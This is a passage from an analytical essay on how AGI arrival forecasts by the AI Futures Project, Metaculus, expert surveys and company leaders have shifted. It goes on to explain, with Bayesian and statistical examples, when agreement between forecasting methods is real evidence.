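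Their next model kept superexponential growth because they found the argument about infinite horizons convincing, but it let users switch to exponential or even slower growth. This one setting can still move the new model's AC date anywhere from 2028 to 2050, according to METR's note on the limits of time horizons. Lifland had also allowed for mistakes in the first model by setting his own median at 2030, about a year later than the first model's output of December 2028.

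### Four revisions

| Revision | What moved | Main stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation, three to five years later | New model |
| April 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | New data, and a lower target |
| August 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo to November 2027, Lifland to January 2030 | New methods, with some new data |
| November 2026 | SAR: Kokotajlo from a 50% chance before 2029 to likely in 2027, with his co-authors agreeing | New data |

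The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has three stages. The first uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires, then simulates when a company will have that much. Growth in chips and staff may slow, which delays the AC, while AI's help with research brings it forward. In the second stage, AI improves at research taste until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The third simulates what happens once AI does all the research. The simulated AI becomes superintelligent within months if its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows until more computing power is available.

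Most of the three-to-five-year delay came from the first stage. The old model had assumed that AI would greatly speed up research well before it could fully automate coding, and the new one assumed a smaller early speedup. The delay did not come from AI becoming less impressive. Kokotajlo wrote that his intuition still put the AC less than five years away and that he had moved his forecast later mostly because he trusted the model more.

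Data mattered more in the April 2026 update. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's new task collection and added three recent models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Sales of Anthropic's coding tool had also reached an annual rate of $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. However, Kokotajlo also lowered his target for the AC from three years to one, which was a judgment based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower target removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, while his median moved by almost a year and a half. On this rough calculation, it explains about a third of the change.

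The August revision changed the method more than the date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added an extrapolation of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and another of revenue, which gave AC dates similar to those from the time-horizon method. The uplift calculation assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess doubled every five months and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

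The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, probably too high. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. This range is much narrower than the 2028 to 2050 range that comes from changing one assumption about time horizons. Even so, Lifland's 90th percentile for the AC was October 2070.

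Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November 2026.

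Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the authors now expect a SAR in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028. To reach these figures, they ran several simple extrapolations, which put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept the August model and discarded every simulated future in which the acceleration had not reached 1.7 by November. The median SAR date in the remaining futures was February 2027. It moved later when they also required an acceleration of about 1.2 in May, because that made the speed-up look more gradual.

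I put little weight on the February date. The model gave what happened a probability of less than 4%, so its surviving runs may have reached the right acceleration for the wrong reasons, and the forecasters could not establish where it had gone wrong. The estimate of 1.7 could also be too high. METR's range for the total speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. The November revision followed from new evidence, but that evidence was a single uncertain estimate for one company.

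### Grading the story against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo also use *AI 2027* as a forecasting tool. For each of its numerical predictions, they calculate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and June 2025. It reached that value in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

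Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. But on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on real software problems, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the forecast of 85%. The authors estimated in early 2026 that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The authors judged most non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. By August 2026, their estimate of the pace was 70% to 90%.

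In the story, AI fully automates coding about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives after about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, putting coding automation in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Without that adjustment, coding automation would come between March and October 2027 at 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

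This method assumes that reality will stay behind the story by a constant factor. But the first two years of *AI 2027* mostly continue existing trends, whereas in 2027 AI begins to accelerate its own development, so accuracy in the first part is little evidence of accuracy in the second. Lifland and colleagues' November estimate puts AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the story, though in February the same forecasters had graded AI's help with research as behind schedule. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so this part of the grading depends heavily on a quantity nobody measures well.

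### What a story adds

A timelines model produces dates and growth rates, but it leaves out events such as a government finding out what a company has built, a rival stealing it, or staff objecting. Scenario writers have to decide what all these people know and do in each month, which can expose gaps that go unnoticed in a model. If AI automates coding in March, for instance, they have to decide whether the company sells the system or keeps it for its own research, which affects both its revenue and how soon the public finds out. A scenario also contains many predictions that can be checked early, whereas the model's main output, the AC date, cannot be checked until an AC arrives or the date passes without one.

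The same detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because each added detail makes it easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, although every future with both events is also a future with a break in relations.

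Some of the steps in *AI 2027* could fail without changing when AGI arrives, so the probability of its date has to be estimated separately from the probability of the whole story. Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028, so he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, the year it arrives in his scenario.

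## Do the methods agree?

Forecasts can agree in the direction they move, in when and how far they move, or in the date they reach. If one forecaster moves from 2060 to 2050 and another from 2030 to 2029, both have moved earlier, but by different amounts, and their dates are still 21 years apart.

The table compares median years for each method. Where a cell holds two years, the forecast changed during that period.

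| Forecast and milestone | About 2020 | 2022–2023 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers, HLMI | | 2060, then 2047 | | | |
| LEAP, AGI if it comes before 2100 | | | | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | |
| XPT superforecasters, "advanced AI" | | 2060 | | | |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2051 | 2028, then 2026 | 2026 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2032 | 2040 | 2030 | 2033 | 2030 |
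| Cotra, transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 | | | |
| Davidson's model, AGI | | 2043 | 2030, with new inputs | | |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2050, then 2030 | 2029, then 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2060 | 2050 | 2031 | 2035 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Anthropic, "powerful AI" | | | Late 2026 or early 2027 | | |
| Ege Erdil, full automation | | | About 2055 | | 2040 |

The medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which collects their old statements. The latest entry for both is the range across Lifland and all his co-authors in their November update. Some entries fit their row only roughly. Kokotajlo's 2030 was for a "point of no return", Lifland's 2060 was for transformative AI, and Erdil's 2055 covered only remote work.

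### Direction

Between 2020 and early 2025, every forecast in the table with at least two values moved earlier overall. The weakest case is Metaculus's general question, which went from 2032 to 2040 and then to 2030, a net shift of only two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, also found that estimates had moved earlier across methods and definitions. But agreement on direction is the easiest kind to get, because a forecast that changes can only move earlier or later.

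Benjamin Todd's 2025 review for 80,000 Hours concluded that every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates, but the evidence clearly supports this for only three of his five groups: AI researchers, Metaculus forecasters and the Samotsvety team. Samotsvety's estimates give the best comparison, because almost the same people took part both times (Samotsvety, 2023). The XPT superforecasters finished their forecasts in 2022, and Todd had no later figure to compare. He wrote only that company leaders "appear" to have shortened their estimates, and at least one may not have.

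Two of those three shifts were also old by then. The published answers from researchers and Samotsvety dated from 2023, so only Metaculus showed what forecasters thought in 2025. When its estimate of AGI's arrival moved two years further into the future, 80,000 Hours noted the change on the page but kept the line about every group, which was still true of Metaculus over a longer period.

Sarma and colleagues had the same difficulty in April 2026. They acknowledged that individual forecasters sometimes move their dates later, but still used 2047, from the 2023 survey, as their figure for expert opinion. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until 2026, so throughout 2025 the survey's latest published change was a jump to earlier dates, even if researchers had since changed their minds. In the table, only the two Metaculus questions and the two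 AI Futures Project forecasters have values for both early 2025 and early 2026, and all four moved later. The other forecasts were too old to show a reversal, so they are not evidence against one.

### Timing and size

Before 2025 the forecasts all moved earlier, but at different times and by different amounts. Kokotajlo's largest change, about 20 years, came during 2020. Cotra's forecast had moved ten years by August 2022, the survey date moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and Lifland's forecast moved 12 years between July 2022 and January 2024. In total, from 2022 to early 2025, Lifland's forecast moved 19 years earlier, Metaculus's general question moved ten, and Kokotajlo's forecast moved one. These totals differ partly because a forecaster who already says 2029 has little room to move earlier.

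The estimates moved together much more closely when they reversed direction in 2025. Between early 2025 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's estimate moved later by about two and a half years, the estimate on Metaculus's general question by three, and Lifland's by three and a half.

FutureSearch's tracker shows the same pattern across 15 entries, covering 13 people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Before 2025, most estimates moved earlier, but the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu's did not. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were among those who moved their estimates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. In early 2026, every estimate that changed moved earlier.

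The tracker's standard is the point when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but FutureSearch accepted any definition reasonably close to that. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), another version of the post, explains that these included both a "superhuman coder" and AI that could do 99% of remote work, and that some people changed their own definition between forecasts. In January 2026 Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and for AGI were three years apart, so switching from one milestone to the other could produce a shift as large as the whole 2025 reversal. The evidence for the reversal is stronger for Lifland and Kokotajlo, because their own records for 2025 follow AGI throughout.

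The unanimity in early 2026 is also only among people who published forecasts. Forecasters whose views haven't changed have little reason to publish an update, so the tracker can't show how many of them there are.

Forecasts continued to move earlier through the year. In November the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expected it by 2030 (Patel, 2026). Most of that change happened over three months.

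### What company leaders have said

Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates. In January 2025, 80,000 Hours summarised their forecasts as AGI in two to five years, though the term was not clearly defined. Anthropic was more specific in March 2025, when it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A fuller description by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that these systems can work alone for days or weeks and that a company could run millions of copies.

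Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, gave that forecast about a 6% chance of being right. Its main argument was that the forecast required progress far faster than any existing trend. METR's trend at the time pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. The time horizon was already well above that in November, at about a working week, which weakens the argument but doesn't make the forecast right. A week of well-defined software work is still far from Nobel-level research in most fields. Redwood Research proposed to call the forecast false if AI was obviously incapable of such research at the start of July 2027.

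It is hard to say whether Amodei's own forecast has moved earlier, because his 2023 forecast and Anthropic's later one describe different levels of capability. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes him as saying in 2023 that AI might be "two or three years" from seeming like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which meant 2025 or 2026. Anthropic's later forecast was for about a year after that, but for a far more capable system.

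Two other leaders made predictions that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported in 2025 that the vast majority of forecasts by outside experts fell far short of what the leaders were warning about.

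### The case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher formerly at Epoch AI, is one of the best-known people who expect AGI to take longer. In November 2026 he debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

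Their main disagreement was over a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, companies have a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Better AI finds ways to use that supply more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks this is possible but that the evidence is too weak to be very confident it will happen. If the loop fades early, further progress would require more chips and data.

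He has also argued that the hardest abilities to automate are ones people barely notice. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* lists common sense, agency (pursuing a goal as circumstances change) and routine physical work. Evolution may have needed a very long time to produce these abilities, while advanced mathematics is a recent human invention that AI has learned comparatively easily. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines.

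Erdil does not expect progress to stall. He predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he said that automating all remote work was about 30 years away. If full automation in 2040 is at least as hard as that, his forecast has moved about 15 years earlier in under two years, far more than Kokotajlo's or Metaculus's over the same period.

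Some other sceptics' views also depend on whether AI speeds up its own development. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the ICML conference, defends treating AI as an ordinary technology unless a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. Patel now expects such self-improvement but accepts part of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

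Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, 13 years before Erdil's median for full automation, yet both thought the difference between 20% and just over 50% was not huge. Suppose, for simplicity, that Erdil's two figures describe the same event. He then gives it 20% before 2029 and another 30 points over the next 11 years or so, a little under three points a year. When probability is spread this thinly over the 2030s, a modest change of mind moves the median a lot. Adding ten points to the years before 2029 would bring Erdil's median forward by almost four years.

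### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters give TED-AI a roughly even chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050. The gap of about 22 years could come from different milestones or different expectations of progress.

Differences in the skill required cannot explain the gap between the two forecasts, because TED-AI requires more skill and so should arrive later. LEAP's conditions on cost, commercial sale and the panel's agreement, however, push its date back, and the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

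Nobody has measured how many years those conditions add, but forecasts of more than one milestone give some clues. In January 2026, Kokotajlo put AGI about a year after the Automated Coder, and Lifland put it three years after. Metaculus's two questions are also about three years apart. If LEAP's extra conditions add five years, which seems high, expectations of progress account for the other 17, or about three-quarters of the gap. This is a rough estimate, and the share due to definitions would be larger for HLMI, which includes physical work.

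Forecasts of a single, fixed milestone that doesn't depend on a definition of AGI support this estimate. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability on METR's test. The longest such horizon was then 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings. The median expert said 2030, which implies a doubling roughly every 20 months. METR's data showed doublings every three to seven months, depending on the period, so the experts expected a sharp slowdown.

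Colleagues can disagree just as much. When Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, they forecast when annual US economic growth would exceed 5%. Barnett's median was between 2035 and 2040, and Erdil's was between 2055 and 2060. In LEAP, everyone answers identically worded questions. Across those questions, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

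Reviewers can also wrongly attribute a gap between estimates to a definition. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked only about feasibility, so the deployment requirement doesn't explain the much later date for full automation.

Definitions and expectations of progress can't be separated completely. Kokotajlo expects automated coders to speed up the research that leads to AGI, so for him the choice of milestone changes the date by only about a year. Someone who doubts that speedup could accept his date for automated coding and still put AGI decades later.

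## When is agreement between methods evidence?

Several forecasts that agree deserve more trust than a single forecast only if they would have been unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. Four economists who rely on the same newspaper will agree whether or not the newspaper is right. Statisticians, philosophers of science and economists have worked out how strongly agreement supports a conclusion under various conditions, mostly without AI in mind.

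### Four reports that agree

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest when written in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Mara, the invented forecaster, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2031, or odds of 1 to 3. She then reads four reports that use different methods and all conclude that AGI is "near", meaning by 2031. Suppose each method had a 75% chance of reaching this conclusion if AGI is near and a 25% chance if it isn't, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3.

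If the four reports are conditionally independent, Mara can multiply her odds by 3 for each one, which brings them to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. But if all four repeat one source, she can multiply by 3 only once, which brings her odds to 1 to 1, or 50%.

Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other. The reports can still be correlated. Before Mara reads any of them, she should give each a 37.5% chance of concluding "near". Once the first one does, AGI looks more likely to be near, so she should raise that figure to 50% for the next. The reports are correlated only because both methods respond to the truth, and this doesn't affect the calculation.

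In practice Mara won't know whether the reports share a source. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that they all do and a 90% chance that they are independent. Her probability that AGI is near would then be 81% instead of 96%. More agreement can lower it further. If ten such reports had all concluded "near", her probability would be only 63%. Ten independent methods that are each right three-quarters of the time would all be right only about 6% of the time, so a shared source becomes the better explanation for their agreement.

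### How many sources are there really?

Most sets of forecasts fall between full independence and pure repetition. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. They focused particularly on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities.

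The simplest case has n forecasts whose errors are equally large on average and equally correlated. Write ρ for the correlation between any two errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each error has variance σ², the average of the n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With m independent forecasts, it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

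m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four methods with ρ = 0.6 are therefore worth 4 ÷ 2.8, or about 1.4 independent ones. A fifth would add only 0.04. As n grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 at this correlation.

| Correlation between errors | Four methods | Ten methods | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
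| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Mara can raise the likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number. Her odds are then 1/3 × 3^1.43, or 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. This step is exact if the errors are normal, equally large and equally correlated, and if all four methods give the same figure. AGI forecasts meet none of these conditions exactly. Their distributions usually have a long tail of late dates. Some pairs of methods also have much more in common than others, so a method unlike the rest should get more weight than the formula gives it.

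The answer also depends heavily on the correlation, ρ. Mara ends up at 71% if ρ is 0.4 and at 55% if it is 0.8. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* likewise found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are. Nobody can measure ρ directly for AGI dates, because that would require comparing many forecasts with a known outcome.

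### Shared truth and shared error

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the methods' *errors*, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their results. If five thermometers in a garden all rise at noon because the day has become warmer, their agreement is good evidence of the warmth. But if all five hang on the same sunny wall, they will all read too high, and adding a sixth to the wall won't correct the error.

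AGI forecasts may move together because AI improved faster than expected and each method detected it, or because all the forecasters relied on one misleading measurement. Only the shared error weakens the evidence, but the two cases can look the same on a chart of median forecasts.

Suppose that all methods of forecasting AGI share an error of typically six years, and that each also has an independent error of typically five. The correlation between any two methods' total errors is then about 0.6. A single method is typically off by 7.8 years, and the average of four by 6.5. Averaging more methods reduces the independent errors but not the shared one, so the average would still typically be off by about six years.

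Experts can share an observation without sharing an error. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. Suppose Ana and Ben both start from a probability of 25% and see the same new result, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Each also has a private piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, so both correctly arrive at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Someone who treated their opinions as independent would multiply the starting odds by 6 twice and get 92%. The correct calculation counts the shared result only once, multiplying the odds by 3 × 2 × 2, and gives 80%. The two experts together are therefore still more informative than either alone. If the shared result is wrong, however, it will mislead both of them.

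### How many climate models are there?

Climate scientists can measure the errors their models share by comparing the models with the climate of recent decades. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (2010), Pennell and Reichler mapped how far each of 24 leading models' simulations differed from the average climate observed between 1979 and 1999. They mapped these errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, then calculated how similar the models' error maps were.

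Pennell and Reichler first removed the error pattern that the 24 models had in common, to measure the remaining similarity. The models then counted as about 7.5 by one statistical method and about 9 by another. With the common pattern kept in, the first method gave only three to four effective models. The lower figure is more relevant here, because a common error is what makes agreement misleading.

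Closely related models explained little of this. Nine pairs of models had especially similar errors, and in every pair the two models came from the same research centre or shared computer code. Yet when the researchers dropped six of these near-duplicates, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the similarity was spread across the whole group. They estimated that a 25th model would have added only 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

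Even three to four may be too high. If all the correlations are equal, the formula behind that figure reduces to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ²), where n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between them. The formula for averaging forecasts uses ρ instead of ρ², so it gives a lower number. A result of 3.5 from 24 models corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, at which the averaging formula makes 24 sources worth fewer than two independent ones.

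The study shows that two dozen research teams with separate models can produce much less information than two dozen independent sources would. Its numbers do not carry over to AGI forecasts. They do not fully carry over even to climate projections, because models that make similar errors about the present climate may make different errors about future change.

### Independent lies

Scientists often trust a result more when several different models produce it. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) gives the classic defence of this practice. Every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so a result might come from a simplification rather than the biology. Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

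One of his examples was the claim that species evolve to use a broader range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. He derived it from three models, one that included genetics and two that did not. He also gave an example of agreement that proved nothing. Two models implied that populations with a higher natural growth rate are smaller on average. But in both, a higher growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster, an unintended effect that may not exist in nature. Adding outside predators to the simpler model could reverse the result.

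The philosopher William Wimsatt used a calculation, described in Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, to explain why agreement between methods is valuable. If each of n methods has a probability p of being wrong, and they fail independently, the probability that all of them are wrong is pⁿ. For four methods that each have a 25% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is about 0.4%.

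The chance that all the methods wrongly agree differs from the chance that an agreed answer is wrong. In Mara's example, when AGI isn't near, four independent methods all conclude "near" 0.4% of the time. Yet after reading four such reports, she should still put the chance that AGI isn't near at almost 4%. The second figure is higher because she started out thinking "not near" three times as likely as "near", and because four correct reports are not very likely even when AGI is near.

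Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins in 1993, arguing that agreement among models proves a result only if at least one of the models is known to be true. Scientists usually know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true. They also pointed out that models built around a common assumption are not independent.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins answered that his critics had misunderstood his purpose. If the shared assumption, C, implies the result when combined with each of the varying simplifications (V₁, V₂ and so on), and those simplifications cover all the reasonable possibilities, then C is responsible for the result. Scientists have to settle separately, by observation, whether C is true.

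Most of Cotra's biological anchors lead to AGI dates within a few decades of one another, but that agreement doesn't support the growth assumptions they share.

According to Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Orzack and Sober returned to the dispute with a co-author in 2025, arguing that a model's result follows from its assumptions by logic alone, so deriving it again teaches us nothing new. Lehtinen replies that people cannot see every consequence of their assumptions, so they do learn something when they find that a result doesn't need an assumption they doubted. But he agrees that learning this does not by itself give the result direct support from data.

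### Could the new method have exposed a mistake?

Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong standard for many scientific cases, including Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He wondered whether the shape of the grains caused the motion, so he tried other kinds of pollen, and they jiggled too. He also wondered whether a life force caused it, so he tried powdered minerals, with the same result. Scientists eventually concluded that moving molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles.

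These experiments were far from independent, because they used nearly the same setup and a flaw in one could easily have affected the others. But each was informative because its result could have favoured a rival explanation. If a life force had caused the motion, the minerals should have stayed still. On Schupbach's account, a new method helps when the favoured explanation predicts the same result as before and a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts a different one.

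Ruling out a rival explanation helps more when the rival was plausible. Suppose that after the pollen experiments someone gives molecules a 40% chance of being the cause, a life force 40% and anything else 20%. The mineral experiment then rules out the life force. If its result was equally likely under the other two explanations, they stay in the ratio of two to one, so the probability of molecules rises to 67%. If the life force had started at only 2%, ruling it out would have changed the other probabilities very little.

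For AGI, one rival explanation of the early dates is that AI systems have become good at tests without becoming equally useful at work. Extrapolating a second set of similar coding tests would not expose this. Extrapolating revenue might, since customers should eventually stop paying more for AI that only does well on tests. (It is an imperfect check, because hype can also raise revenue for a while.)

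Harris (2025) objects in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account works for experiments but fails for many sets of models. The motion of molecules explains why both pollen and minerals jiggle. But even if a prediction is true, its truth alone doesn't explain why several models make it, because the models must also be suited to the question. If their assumptions contradict one another, perhaps only one of them can be right for the right reasons. Models of AGI's arrival have this problem too. One estimates the computation AGI requires from brains, another estimates it from the quality of AI's text, and the two estimates can't both be correct.

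Such agreement can still be good evidence, as Harris shows with a detective story. In Room A, at most one person saw a murder, and the rest can only guess or lie. Several of them name the same suspect without having conferred. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are five equally likely suspects and four people in the room. Exactly one of the four saw the murder and tells the truth, while the others guess at random. Each suspect starts with a 20% chance of being guilty. If all four people name the same suspect, his chance rises to 40% after the first, 60% after the second, 80% after the third and 100% after the fourth, even though three of the four were guessing. In Room B, everyone has agreed in advance to give the same answer, so the detective learns nothing more after the first person speaks.

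In the story's third and most realistic case, the detective doesn't know which room she is in. A reader of AGI forecasts is in much the same position. Agreement on one date is informative if forecasters with wrong assumptions would have scattered across different dates, but not if forecasters adjusted their assumptions until the date looked reasonable to their colleagues.

### Information cascades

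People can also come to agree by paying attention to one another, even if they share no data or assumptions. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this process, which they called an information cascade, can lead sensible people to the wrong answer.

In a simple version of their model, forecasters announce one after another whether AGI will come "early" or "late", which start out equally likely. Each has a private piece of evidence that points the right way two-thirds of the time, and each hears the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. A forecaster who finds the two answers equally likely goes with her own evidence.

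Suppose the first two forecasters both announce "early". The third can infer that both had evidence for "early". Even if his own evidence points to "late", theirs outweighs it two to one, so he announces "early" as well. Because he would have done so whatever his evidence was, the fourth forecaster learns nothing from his announcement. She is in the same position he was in and also announces "early", as does everyone after her.

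There is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two forecasters both have misleading evidence, and a 4 in 9 chance that both have correct evidence. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two start afresh. So one in five cascades settles on the wrong answer, however many people take part. If a hundred forecasters instead wrote down their own conclusions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost always be right.

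A listener who hears a hundred people announce the same view may therefore have the evidence of only two. This also makes a cascade fragile, because one good piece of new public evidence can outweigh what those two knew, and everyone may then switch at about the same time. So a sudden shared reversal does not prove that many people have made separate discoveries.

AGI forecasters usually publish probabilities and often their reasons, which makes a pure cascade less likely. Someone whose private evidence points to a late arrival can slightly lower her probability of an early one, whereas a one-word answer would hide that evidence. The risk is greater when forecasters see only each other's median years and can't tell how much each median was influenced by the others.

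### Should a pooled forecast be more extreme?

When forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, their average is too cautious. Suppose four people start at 50% and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all four pieces would have odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

Some forecasting projects correct for this by "extremizing", or pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by US intelligence in the early 2010s, did this with some success. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

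Extremizing produces overconfident forecasts when the forecasters have the same evidence. If all four people reached 70% because of the same report, 70% was already right and 84% is too high. A team that has discussed its evidence thoroughly therefore needs less extremizing than a group of strangers, or none at all.

Pushing a forecast away from 50% can also be a mistake. Each of Mara's four reports would, on its own, raise her forecast from 25% to 50%. Their average is 50%, and odds of 1 to 1 stay the same when raised to any power, so ordinary extremizing would leave her at 50% however many reports agreed. She should instead push away from her starting point of 25%, by raising the likelihood ratio of one report to the power of the effective number of sources, as in the earlier calculation. One effective source gives 50%, about 1.4 give 62% and four give 96%.

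Forecasters can use resolved short-range questions to find which extremizing power would have worked best, but they have no comparable set of resolved AGI questions. Pushing a whole timeline's probabilities away from 50% leaves the median date unchanged but moves the 10% and 90% dates closer to it. This makes the forecast look more precise, which is unjustified if the combined forecasts share errors.

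### Tests for informative agreement

Anyone who wants to know whether a set of AGI forecasts agrees for good reasons can try the following:

- Ask what date each method would have given if AGI were far off. A method that would have given an early date anyway has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing.
- Name the most plausible way for all the existing forecasts to be wrong, then check whether the new method could have exposed it.
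- Trace each date back to its data and count each observation once, including any that several forecasts share.
- Find out whether the forecasters settled on their answers before they saw anyone else's.
- Change one assumption that the methods have in common and see how many of the dates move, and how far.
- Look at questions that have already resolved. If the methods missed in the same direction, or if their revisions kept moving the same way so that anyone could have predicted the next one, they may share an error about AGI as well.

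## Do the methods draw on the same evidence and people?

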